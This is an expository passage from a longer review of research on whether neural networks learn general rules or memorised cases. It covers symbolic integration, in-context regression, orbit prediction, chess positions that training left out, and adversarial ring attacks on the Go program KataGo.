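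In the later *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), the network chooses one integration rule at a time and a symbolic engine applies it, so the network has fewer chances to get a coefficient wrong. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) trains networks to rank existing algorithms instead of writing integrals. It also finds that data generated by the backward and by-parts methods has too little variety, and it adds other ways to generate examples, including one based on the constraints that make a function integrable.

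### Wider coverage or a general rule

Drawing more examples from the same distribution does not remove these limits. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) points out that the Collatz networks were trained on far more examples than they could memorise, and the differences between bases remained. Changing the distribution can help much more when there are only a few kinds of hard case and they rarely appear in the samples. Two random four-digit numbers share their first three digits only about once in 900 pairs, so a network trained to compare uniformly sampled numbers gets few examples in which the last digit matters. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) therefore also trains on balanced samples, in which identical pairs make up 20% of the examples.

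A network may need to learn only a finite set of cases, as with Wei's adder, which repeats one small rule in every column. Finding divisors involves an endless series of primes, and computing Collatz steps involves an endless series of loop lengths. Charton's transformers learned these a few at a time. Better sampling helped them learn more, but there is no sign that it led any network to a general procedure that works without learning each one separately.

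Charton and Narayanan similarly conclude that their own networks learned a near-perfect approximation for a large class of inputs but no general algorithm. They think this is true of deep learning in general, because finite training data always leaves some inputs uncovered. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova proved that their trained networks are correct on graphs of every size, so the conclusion doesn't hold for all deep learning.

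The eigenvalue networks are the best candidates for having learned a general rule through sampling alone, since training on one distribution of matrices was enough for them to work on six others. But every transfer test used matrices of the same size as in training and accepted approximate answers. The tests also don't show how much the networks relied on the rare training examples that resembled the test matrices. The same question arises when researchers vary the number of distinct tasks in training.

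## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can often do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model may infer the task from the examples, or it may match them to a task in its training data.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a transformer trained from scratch on linear functions. Each prompt has its own hidden list of 20 coefficients, w. Each input x is also a list of 20 numbers, and its answer is y = w · x, the sum of each number multiplied by its coefficient. The prompt contains several pairs (x, y) and then a new x, and the network has to predict the new y. All inputs and coefficients came from the standard Gaussian distribution, and training used 32 million lists of coefficients.

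Twenty noiseless pairs are enough to find w exactly by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. A network that looked up the best match among the 32 million lists would have an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct lists, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and its error was close to the original network's. So the network was not looking up a single stored function, but it might still have been blending many.

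### Two estimators

Suppose the answers include random noise with variance σ². Let the inputs seen so far be the rows of a table X, and let y now stand for the list of their answers. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Without σ²I, this is least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, and its effect fades as examples accumulate. If the true coefficients come from a standard Gaussian, no other method has a lower average squared error.

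The rival estimator is tied to the training tasks w₁, …, w_M, each of which is one list of coefficients:

ŵ = s₁w₁ + … + s_M w_M, with sᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The shares sᵢ add up to 1. Because ‖y − Xwᵢ‖² is the total squared error of task i on the examples, tasks that fit the examples well get large shares. This training-task average is the best possible method if every prompt uses one of the M tasks and each task is equally likely.

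Take a single coefficient, with training tasks +1 and −1 and σ = 1. A prompt has the true coefficient 3 and contains one noiseless pair, x = 1 and y = 3. Ridge regression gives 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Task +1 misses the answer by 2 and task −1 misses it by 4, so the training-task average is

(e⁻² − e⁻⁸) / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸) = 0.995

After nine such pairs, ridge regression gives 27/(9 + 1) = 2.7, while the average never exceeds 1, however many examples the prompt contains. But the average does better if the true coefficient is 1. After the pair x = 1 and y = 1, it gives 0.76, while ridge regression gives 0.5. All training prompts are of this kind, so training favors the average.

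### From a list of tasks to a rule

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with both estimators in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each regression task had 8 coefficients, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. They varied the number of training tasks, then tested each network on those tasks and on new ones drawn from the same Gaussian.

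With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the training-task average. It did about as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Some of this shift would happen with any method, because a long list of Gaussian tasks resembles the Gaussian itself, so the training-task average also converges to ridge regression. But the network approached ridge regression with far fewer tasks than the average did.

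To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and trained on more prompts. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network closer, although copying the training-task average would have given a lower training loss. Even with 32,768 tasks, each appeared in about 3,900 of the 128 million prompts in a standard run, so the network had plenty of chances to learn them individually. Its success on new tasks therefore depended on training not fully minimising the loss.

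The researchers also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the training-task average. One trained on 1,024 tasks beat the average but not ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. The improvement does not seem to come from storing the training tasks imprecisely. The researchers modified the average to include a small range of tasks around each training task, with the width that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better at moderate numbers of training tasks.

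The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the network less accurate.

### Why training settles on one strategy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture of the two estimators, in which the training-task average has the share 1/(1 + e^−η), with

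η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the average's loss is than the general method's on the training tasks, and C measures how much more complex the average is. The researchers estimate each method's complexity from the compressed size of its code and data, which for the average includes the whole list of tasks.

Early in training, N is small and C dominates, so the network behaves like ridge regression. The first term then grows, and the training-task average can take over. Adding tasks makes the list longer, which raises C, and reduces the advantage ΔL. The takeover comes at

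N* = (C / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would delay it fourfold. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the networks solved new tasks for a while and then lost the ability, even as their loss on the training tasks fell.

With three fitted constants, the formula accounts for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. The fit is impressive, but it covers only prompts from training tasks, where memorising does no visible harm. The formula also assumes that the size of a compressed file reflects how hard a method is for a transformer to implement.

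Unlike Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues report that even networks with many training tasks drift slowly towards the memorising strategy, though they show this on a different task, predicting which balls come out of an urn. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller network four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Both findings could be right if the switch to memorising takes longer than anyone trains, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the time could approach infinity when the two strategies give nearly the same outputs. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds the same difference between few and many training tasks in a simplified network. With 10 training tasks, further training increased the error on new tasks, while with 100 the error fell steadily.

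### Tasks from a region that training left out

The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' study lay among the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a list of 10 coefficients whose squares add up to 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere extending to an angle φ from one pole.

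With φ below about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With φ above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the answers moved the transition to about 135°. The best estimator for prompts from the cap would do badly at the opposite pole, because it gives no weight to tasks outside the cap. The networks did better there because, as before, they had not learned the estimator that was best for their training data.

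In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere, so the omitted region is small. However, the transition was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. Every omitted task is the opposite of a training task, so a network could solve it by reversing the signs of the answers in the prompt, applying what it had learned and reversing the result. This method can't fully explain the transition, because it would already work at 90°.

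Even with a wide cap, a network trained on too few tasks fails on new ones. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks each, with different caps. Some networks failed on all new tasks, some solved new tasks only inside the cap, and some solved them everywhere.

Networks fail more clearly if some directions never occur in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used 20 coefficients but drew the training tasks from a 10-dimensional subspace. The networks failed on tasks outside it, while least squares did not. Goddard and colleagues think their own networks succeeded because their test tasks differed less from the training tasks. Another difference is that even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in every direction. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training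 a simplified model on several different subspaces can let it succeed on tasks with zero probability in training, and reports the same for a GPT-2-style transformer.

### Modular tasks

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, replaced real numbers with arithmetic modulo 29. Each task is a pair (a, b), and the answer to an input (x, y) is

z = ax + by mod 29

The prompt contains up to 32 examples but not the values of a or b. There are 841 possible tasks. Six-layer networks began to solve unseen tasks when they had trained on about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total, but their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. With exactly 256 tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then faded with further training, so the researchers had to stop training early to preserve it.

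He and colleagues identified two methods. The simpler one, which they call ratio matching, works if the new input is a multiple of an input in the prompt. Suppose the modulus is 5 and the prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 4. The input (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 2), since 6 = 1 modulo 5, so its answer is 3 × 4 = 12 = 2. The other method, modular regression, combines examples. If the prompt also shows that (0, 1) gives 1, then (1, 3) is the sum of the two inputs and its answer is 4 + 1 = 0.

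Modular regression can find every answer from two examples that are not multiples of each other. Ratio matching covers only about 29% of inputs after ten random examples when the modulus is 29. Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching throughout. Four-layer networks started with ratio matching but switched to modular regression at around ten examples, which made them nearly perfect on unseen tasks.

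The networks' internals support this account. An attention head arranges numbers on circles, much as in the networks for modular addition. After two examples, the last layer of a four-layer network singles out inputs whose ratio y/x matches one of the examples, but after more examples it groups inputs by their correct answer. The researchers do not know what every part of the deeper networks does. The unseen tasks came from the same table of 841 as the training tasks, so this test did not leave out a region, whereas Goddard and colleagues did.

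### Rescaled coefficients and shifted inputs

Garg and colleagues tested new tasks and changed inputs separately, by multiplying either the coefficients or the inputs by a constant. Neither change affects the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data. The table gives their network's error after 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
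| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

The network also had trouble when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. It performed well under other changes, such as noisy answers and inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace. When each coordinate had the same sign in all the examples but not in the new input, the error after 40 examples was only 0.004. A method that copied answers from similar examples would have done much worse.

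Changing the inputs may cause more error than changing the coefficients because a network can build the spread of the training inputs into its weights. With one coefficient, w, and inputs of variance 1, the average of x · y over many examples is close to w. If all the inputs double, the average is close to 4w. Least squares still gets w because it divides by the average of x² in the prompt, but a rule with the training variance built in gets about 4w. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a trained single layer with a simplified form of attention still works on new tasks but not when the spread of the inputs changes. Garg's network is far more accurate than such a simple average, so the comparison is only suggestive.

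Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, also found that transformers handle mild shifts well but not severe ones. The direction of the shift matters too. Garg's network, trained on inputs from all 20 dimensions, succeeded on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. But when Hill and colleagues trained networks on inputs from such a subspace, the networks failed on the full space.

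Large coefficients can also cause failures. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained networks on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range. It rose to 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10, while least squares stayed exact. Always answering 0 would give errors of about 4 and 44 on those two tests, so the network was not much better than that on the −10 to 10 range.

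A final normalisation step prevents the network from giving very large answers, but a network trained without that step failed in much the same way, with errors of 0.63 and 36. Naim and colleagues also found that attention narrows to very few positions when the new input is far outside the training range. Flattening the attention, in finished networks or during training, did not fix the problem, so the narrowing may be a symptom rather than the cause.

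### New families of functions

Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions computed by ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons, then tested it on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. A small ReLU network fitted to the same examples by gradient descent had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003, while least squares needs only 20 examples to reach zero error. The transformer was treating the linear functions as if a ReLU network had produced them. Linear functions were special cases of the training family, because the difference between two ReLU neurons can equal any linear function, though random sampling would essentially never produce one. ARC's hand-built network for lists of two uses the same kind of difference to recover the first number.

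Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of function that it had not seen in training. It performed poorly, and behaved as if it were fitting the examples with the closest function of a kind it had seen. The evidence that models can solve new tasks is thus much stronger for new functions of a familiar kind than for new kinds of function.

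### Whether the network runs ridge regression

The match that Raventós and colleagues found does not show that the network runs ridge regression. The same estimate can come from inverting a matrix or from improving a guess step by step. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows how to build a transformer that approximates ridge regression, but not that training produces one. Other researchers read out a prediction at each layer and compare how the predictions improve with the progress of known step-by-step methods. Some find that the improvement resembles gradient descent, while *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that it resembles a faster type of method, like Newton's. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that findings about simplified models may not carry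 over to standard transformers.

Precision is a problem for all these accounts. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' errors level off at around 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent.

Hill and colleagues go further and conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how the networks generalise. Their results do count against exact least squares, but a learned version of gradient descent could fail in similar ways. With one coefficient and one example, each step of gradient descent is

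new w = w + r · x · (y − w · x)

where r is a fixed step size. Each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − r · x². With r = 0.5 and x = 1, the error halves every time. With x = 3, it becomes 3.5 times as large and changes sign, so the method fails on inputs that are merely larger. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) also analyses a simplified model that uses a form of gradient descent but projects the data onto the training subspace. Its error grows with the angle between a new task and that subspace, however long the prompt is.

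Naim and colleagues multiplied all the answers in a prompt by the same constant. Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed σ², and gradient descent starting from zero would all multiply their predictions by that constant too, but the networks' predictions grew much more slowly, even without the final normalisation. So the networks were not running any of these methods, at least at that scale, though they might still run an approximate version of one on prompts like those in training.

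## Orbits, chess and Go: whether a network has the rules behind its data

Gravity determines where a planet goes next, and the rules of a game determine which moves are legal. Orbit data and game records contain only the results, and a network trained on them can become very accurate without learning the rules that produced them. Researchers have tested whether such networks learned the rules by fine-tuning them to answer new questions, and by giving them positions that their training data could not contain. In Go, they have also trained a second network to find the first one's mistakes.

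### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

Newton's law gives the pull between a planet and its sun as

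F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network could use this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces instead of positions. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's forces at the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces it predicted on others. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, but the network had also received two true forces from each test orbit, so only the effect of distance was left to work out. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them was

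F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. A second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better than the first.

The results are good evidence that the network's predicted forces follow no simple law, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits the predictions well, a search can return very different formulas for similar data.

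### Same state, same answer

A network might fail to predict force for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network on many small datasets whose made-up answers depended only on the state, meaning whatever determines what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of black and white discs on the board. For an orbit, it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

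The simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. Its moves are left, right and stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Suppose one dataset assigns the answer 1 to position 2, and the network trains on the first sequence. If it generalises by position, it will also answer 1 to the second. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 datasets of 100 examples, assigning 0 or 1 to each state at random every time, and calculated two scores:

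same-state score = how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer

different-state score = how often two inputs in different states get different answers

On both rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, while one that answers at random gets the reverse, so a good result requires high scores on both.

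| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on move sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on move sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on 20 million Othello games left the transformer's same-state score almost unchanged and lowered its different-state score. Yet the move it rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time. The networks also scored 100% for legal moves on the line, but that means little because "stay" is always legal. Probe scores on the line were higher when the line had fewer positions. On orbits, a version of the probe for continuous answers gave similar results. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

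The networks seem to group boards partly by their legal moves. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's different-state score was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board. Even when a network got some discs wrong, the board it produced often allowed exactly the right set of moves.

A network with a low score can still have information about the board. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a few moves later, so an LSTM whose top choice is legal 99.6% of the time must store more than the current legal moves. The transformer's earlier training also helped it answer new questions about the board. It correctly identified which colour had more discs after each move 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training.

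### Bins, noise and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network failed on orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network learned a separate list of numbers for each bin. At the start of training, the lists for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its list in the trained network using a linear formula, but the best formula accounted for only 86% of the variation. Positions recovered this way turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to work out forces.

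Liu and colleagues then measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. On a simpler task with one coordinate, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where R² is the share of variation that the formula for position captures. By this rule, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. They accept that a network could store positions in a form that a linear formula misses. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions so accurately that it probably did so to some extent.

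A rough calculation suggests another difficulty with bins. The effect of gravity on three successive positions is approximately

next position − 2 · current position + previous position

For the Earth at weekly intervals, this is at most 0.0145 times the Earth-sun distance. Each bin was 0.0143 times that distance wide, and rounding the three positions to bins can change the result by up to two bins. Three weekly positions therefore give very little information about the force on the Earth, and less about the force on planets further out. The network had to combine many earlier positions to predict weekly positions well.

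The alternative to bins is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network runs on its own predictions. A small error makes the next prediction worse, and the predicted planet may eventually fall into the sun or fly away. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, bins could work better when the training set was large, which fits Vafa and colleagues' result.

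The network still did not arrive at Newton's law when it could use the last 100 positions. Its internal values encoded the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses. The model fits a curve to the past positions and continues along it. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

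Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + (time step)² · acceleration

In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration at distance r is 1/r² towards the sun, and the time step is 0.2. If a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around the sun at (0, 0) has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula then gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without the acceleration, the prediction would be (1.020, 0.199), which is outside the orbit. To predict the next position accurately from only two positions, a network therefore has to work out the acceleration or something equivalent.

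### Whether the reply rebuts the result

Liu and colleagues agree that Vafa and colleagues' network had not found Newton's law, so they explain the original result more than they rebut it. Their test is also easier, because every orbit in their data has the same sun and no masses vary. The force therefore depends only on position, whereas Vafa and colleagues' network also had to account for masses. Liu and colleagues looked for the force among their networks' internal values, but they did not fine-tune the networks to output forces or repeat the inductive bias probe. A network can contain a value without using it, so an ablation would strengthen their case.

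As with the networks that learned to sort, the designers supplied part of the answer. They limited the network to two positions, which builds in the fact that a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity. Accuracy alone would not have led anyone to this choice, since networks given a longer history made smaller errors.

The reply changes what the failure might mean. Vafa and colleagues describe their network as relying on heuristics, but fitting an ellipse is an exact method for a single planet around a heavy sun, whatever the size of the orbit. A network that did this accurately would have a general algorithm for predicting such orbits, even if it did not represent force. Liu and colleagues found ellipse-fitting in their own networks, so it is unclear whether the original network used this method.

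A test could distinguish the two methods by giving the planet a push halfway through its orbit. After two positions on the new orbit, a force-based network would predict correctly again, while a network that fitted one ellipse to the whole history would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model can cope with radically new situations, but they report no test of this kind.

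### Chess positions that training left out

Chess allows a more direct test of rules, because software can check whether any move is legal. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from online games to predict the move that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rated best. The network receives only the current position, does not search ahead, and chooses among 1,968 moves without being restricted to legal ones.

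A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, so a player can end up with three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues removed all such positions, about 2.5 million, from the training data and tested the network on positions of this kind. They also tested it on starting positions with the back row shuffled, including those of an established variant called Chess960, and on artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights and up to four white rooks. The table's values are percentages, and the last three columns show how often the network's move was among those Stockfish rated best.

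| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top 3 | Among its top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
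| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 | 84.6 |
| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

Legal moves remained common because the rules apply to each piece separately. A knight moves the same way however many other knights there are, so a network that has learned the rule from boards with two knights can apply it to a fifteenth knight. One rule does depend on the rest of the board. A piece is pinned, and may not move, if moving it would expose its own king to capture. The network made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces, but 342 of the puzzles contained a pin, so it usually handled pins correctly.

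A good move depends on the whole position and on the opponent's possible replies. Stockfish searches through these replies, while the network chooses a move in a single pass, using patterns that accompanied good moves in training. These patterns can produce bad moves when the pieces are arranged differently. In 695 of the 959 Chess960 starting positions, which rearrange the pieces behind the pawns, the network moved the pawn on d2 or c2 two squares forward. Stockfish did so in only 267. The network seems to have kept the openings of standard chess.

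However, disagreement with Stockfish exaggerates the network's loss of skill, because a position may have several good moves. In the puzzles, where only one move is good, the network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell by less than three percentage points. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, which may partly explain the low agreement in positions with extra pieces. A better measure would be how much each of the network's moves worsens its position, as judged by Stockfish.

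The network's top-ten figures of 84.6% and 88.8% are weak evidence of skill, because there are few moves to choose from. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and only 12 without one-square pawn moves, which both the network and Stockfish rarely play. A random choice among those 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time. The network's figure of about 50% for the top three is better evidence, since a random choice would get 25%.

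On the boards crowded with knights, the network showed no clear sign of skill. Nine knights and three rooks could easily have about 75 legal moves between them. A random choice among 75 moves would match Stockfish's first choice 1.3% of the time, its top three 4% and its top ten 13.3%, which is very close to the network's results. The network followed the rules on nine boards in ten but seems to have been almost unable to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

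Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened chess programs. It won 61% of the available points in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it won 15%, although 96% of its moves were legal. Black wins at Horde by capturing every pawn, a goal the network had never trained for. It still won 45 of its 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too.

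The network played both people and programs on a public chess server, and its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in standard fast games (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also cannot use their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. A rating against people may therefore hide a fall in the network's skill.

### Rings of stones in Go

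In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers began to attack it, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search examines possible continuations. Visits per move measure the amount of search, and with 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

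In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so its wins came from exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than from strong play overall.

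The attacker leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, the network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and beat a leading KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

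Large rings are rare in ordinary Go. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has estimated that they matter in fewer than 0.1% of games, and has suggested how the network might misjudge them. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other. This works for a line or a branching group, because each liberty is added once. In a ring, the sum returns to where it started and keeps growing. If the ring has 20 stones and four liberties, a sum that has moved 40 steps has gone round twice and reached eight, which would make the group appear safer than it is.

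Wu found that breaking the ring, so that its stones no longer form a closed loop, usually removes the misjudgement, even if the enemy group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differ only by a stone that completes the loop. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts in a similar way. These results are good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties, so double counting remains a hypothesis.

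Self-play may have let the mistake persist. If both players evaluate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the training games rarely include its capture. Search helps less than one might expect because the same network evaluates the positions it reaches, and the error becomes obvious only when the search gets as far as the capture.

### Repairs that covered the known attacks

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

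Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first of the other two, they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo, over nine rounds. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won by using rings. The December 2023 figures also appear in *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the study.

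| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the program from the nine rounds, without using the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. They also found an attack on the December 2023 program that does not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it making the capture it needs. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and became less effective with more search.

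The new ring attacks differ in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside. These details barely affect how to defend, and a person who understands the trick can handle all of them. The defended programs handled the versions they had trained on, usually winning over 95% of games against the previous attacker, but failed on slightly different ones. A program that counted each liberty once, however the stones were connected, would not have this particular weakness. The extra training seems instead to have taught KataGo about particular kinds of ring, much as Charton's networks learned divisors a few primes at a time. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a complete defence.

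The vision transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolution causes the problem. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a similar weakness in networks that had learned Go without self-play, from a million games between strong human players. They tested the networks against the original attacker, playing 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. A convolutional network lost 70% of the games, while a network that combined convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%.

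These networks are weaker than KataGo and might have lost some of the games for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that networks can learn the mistake without self-play. Large rings hardly ever occur in human or self-play games, so a rule that fails on rings barely increases a network's training loss on either.

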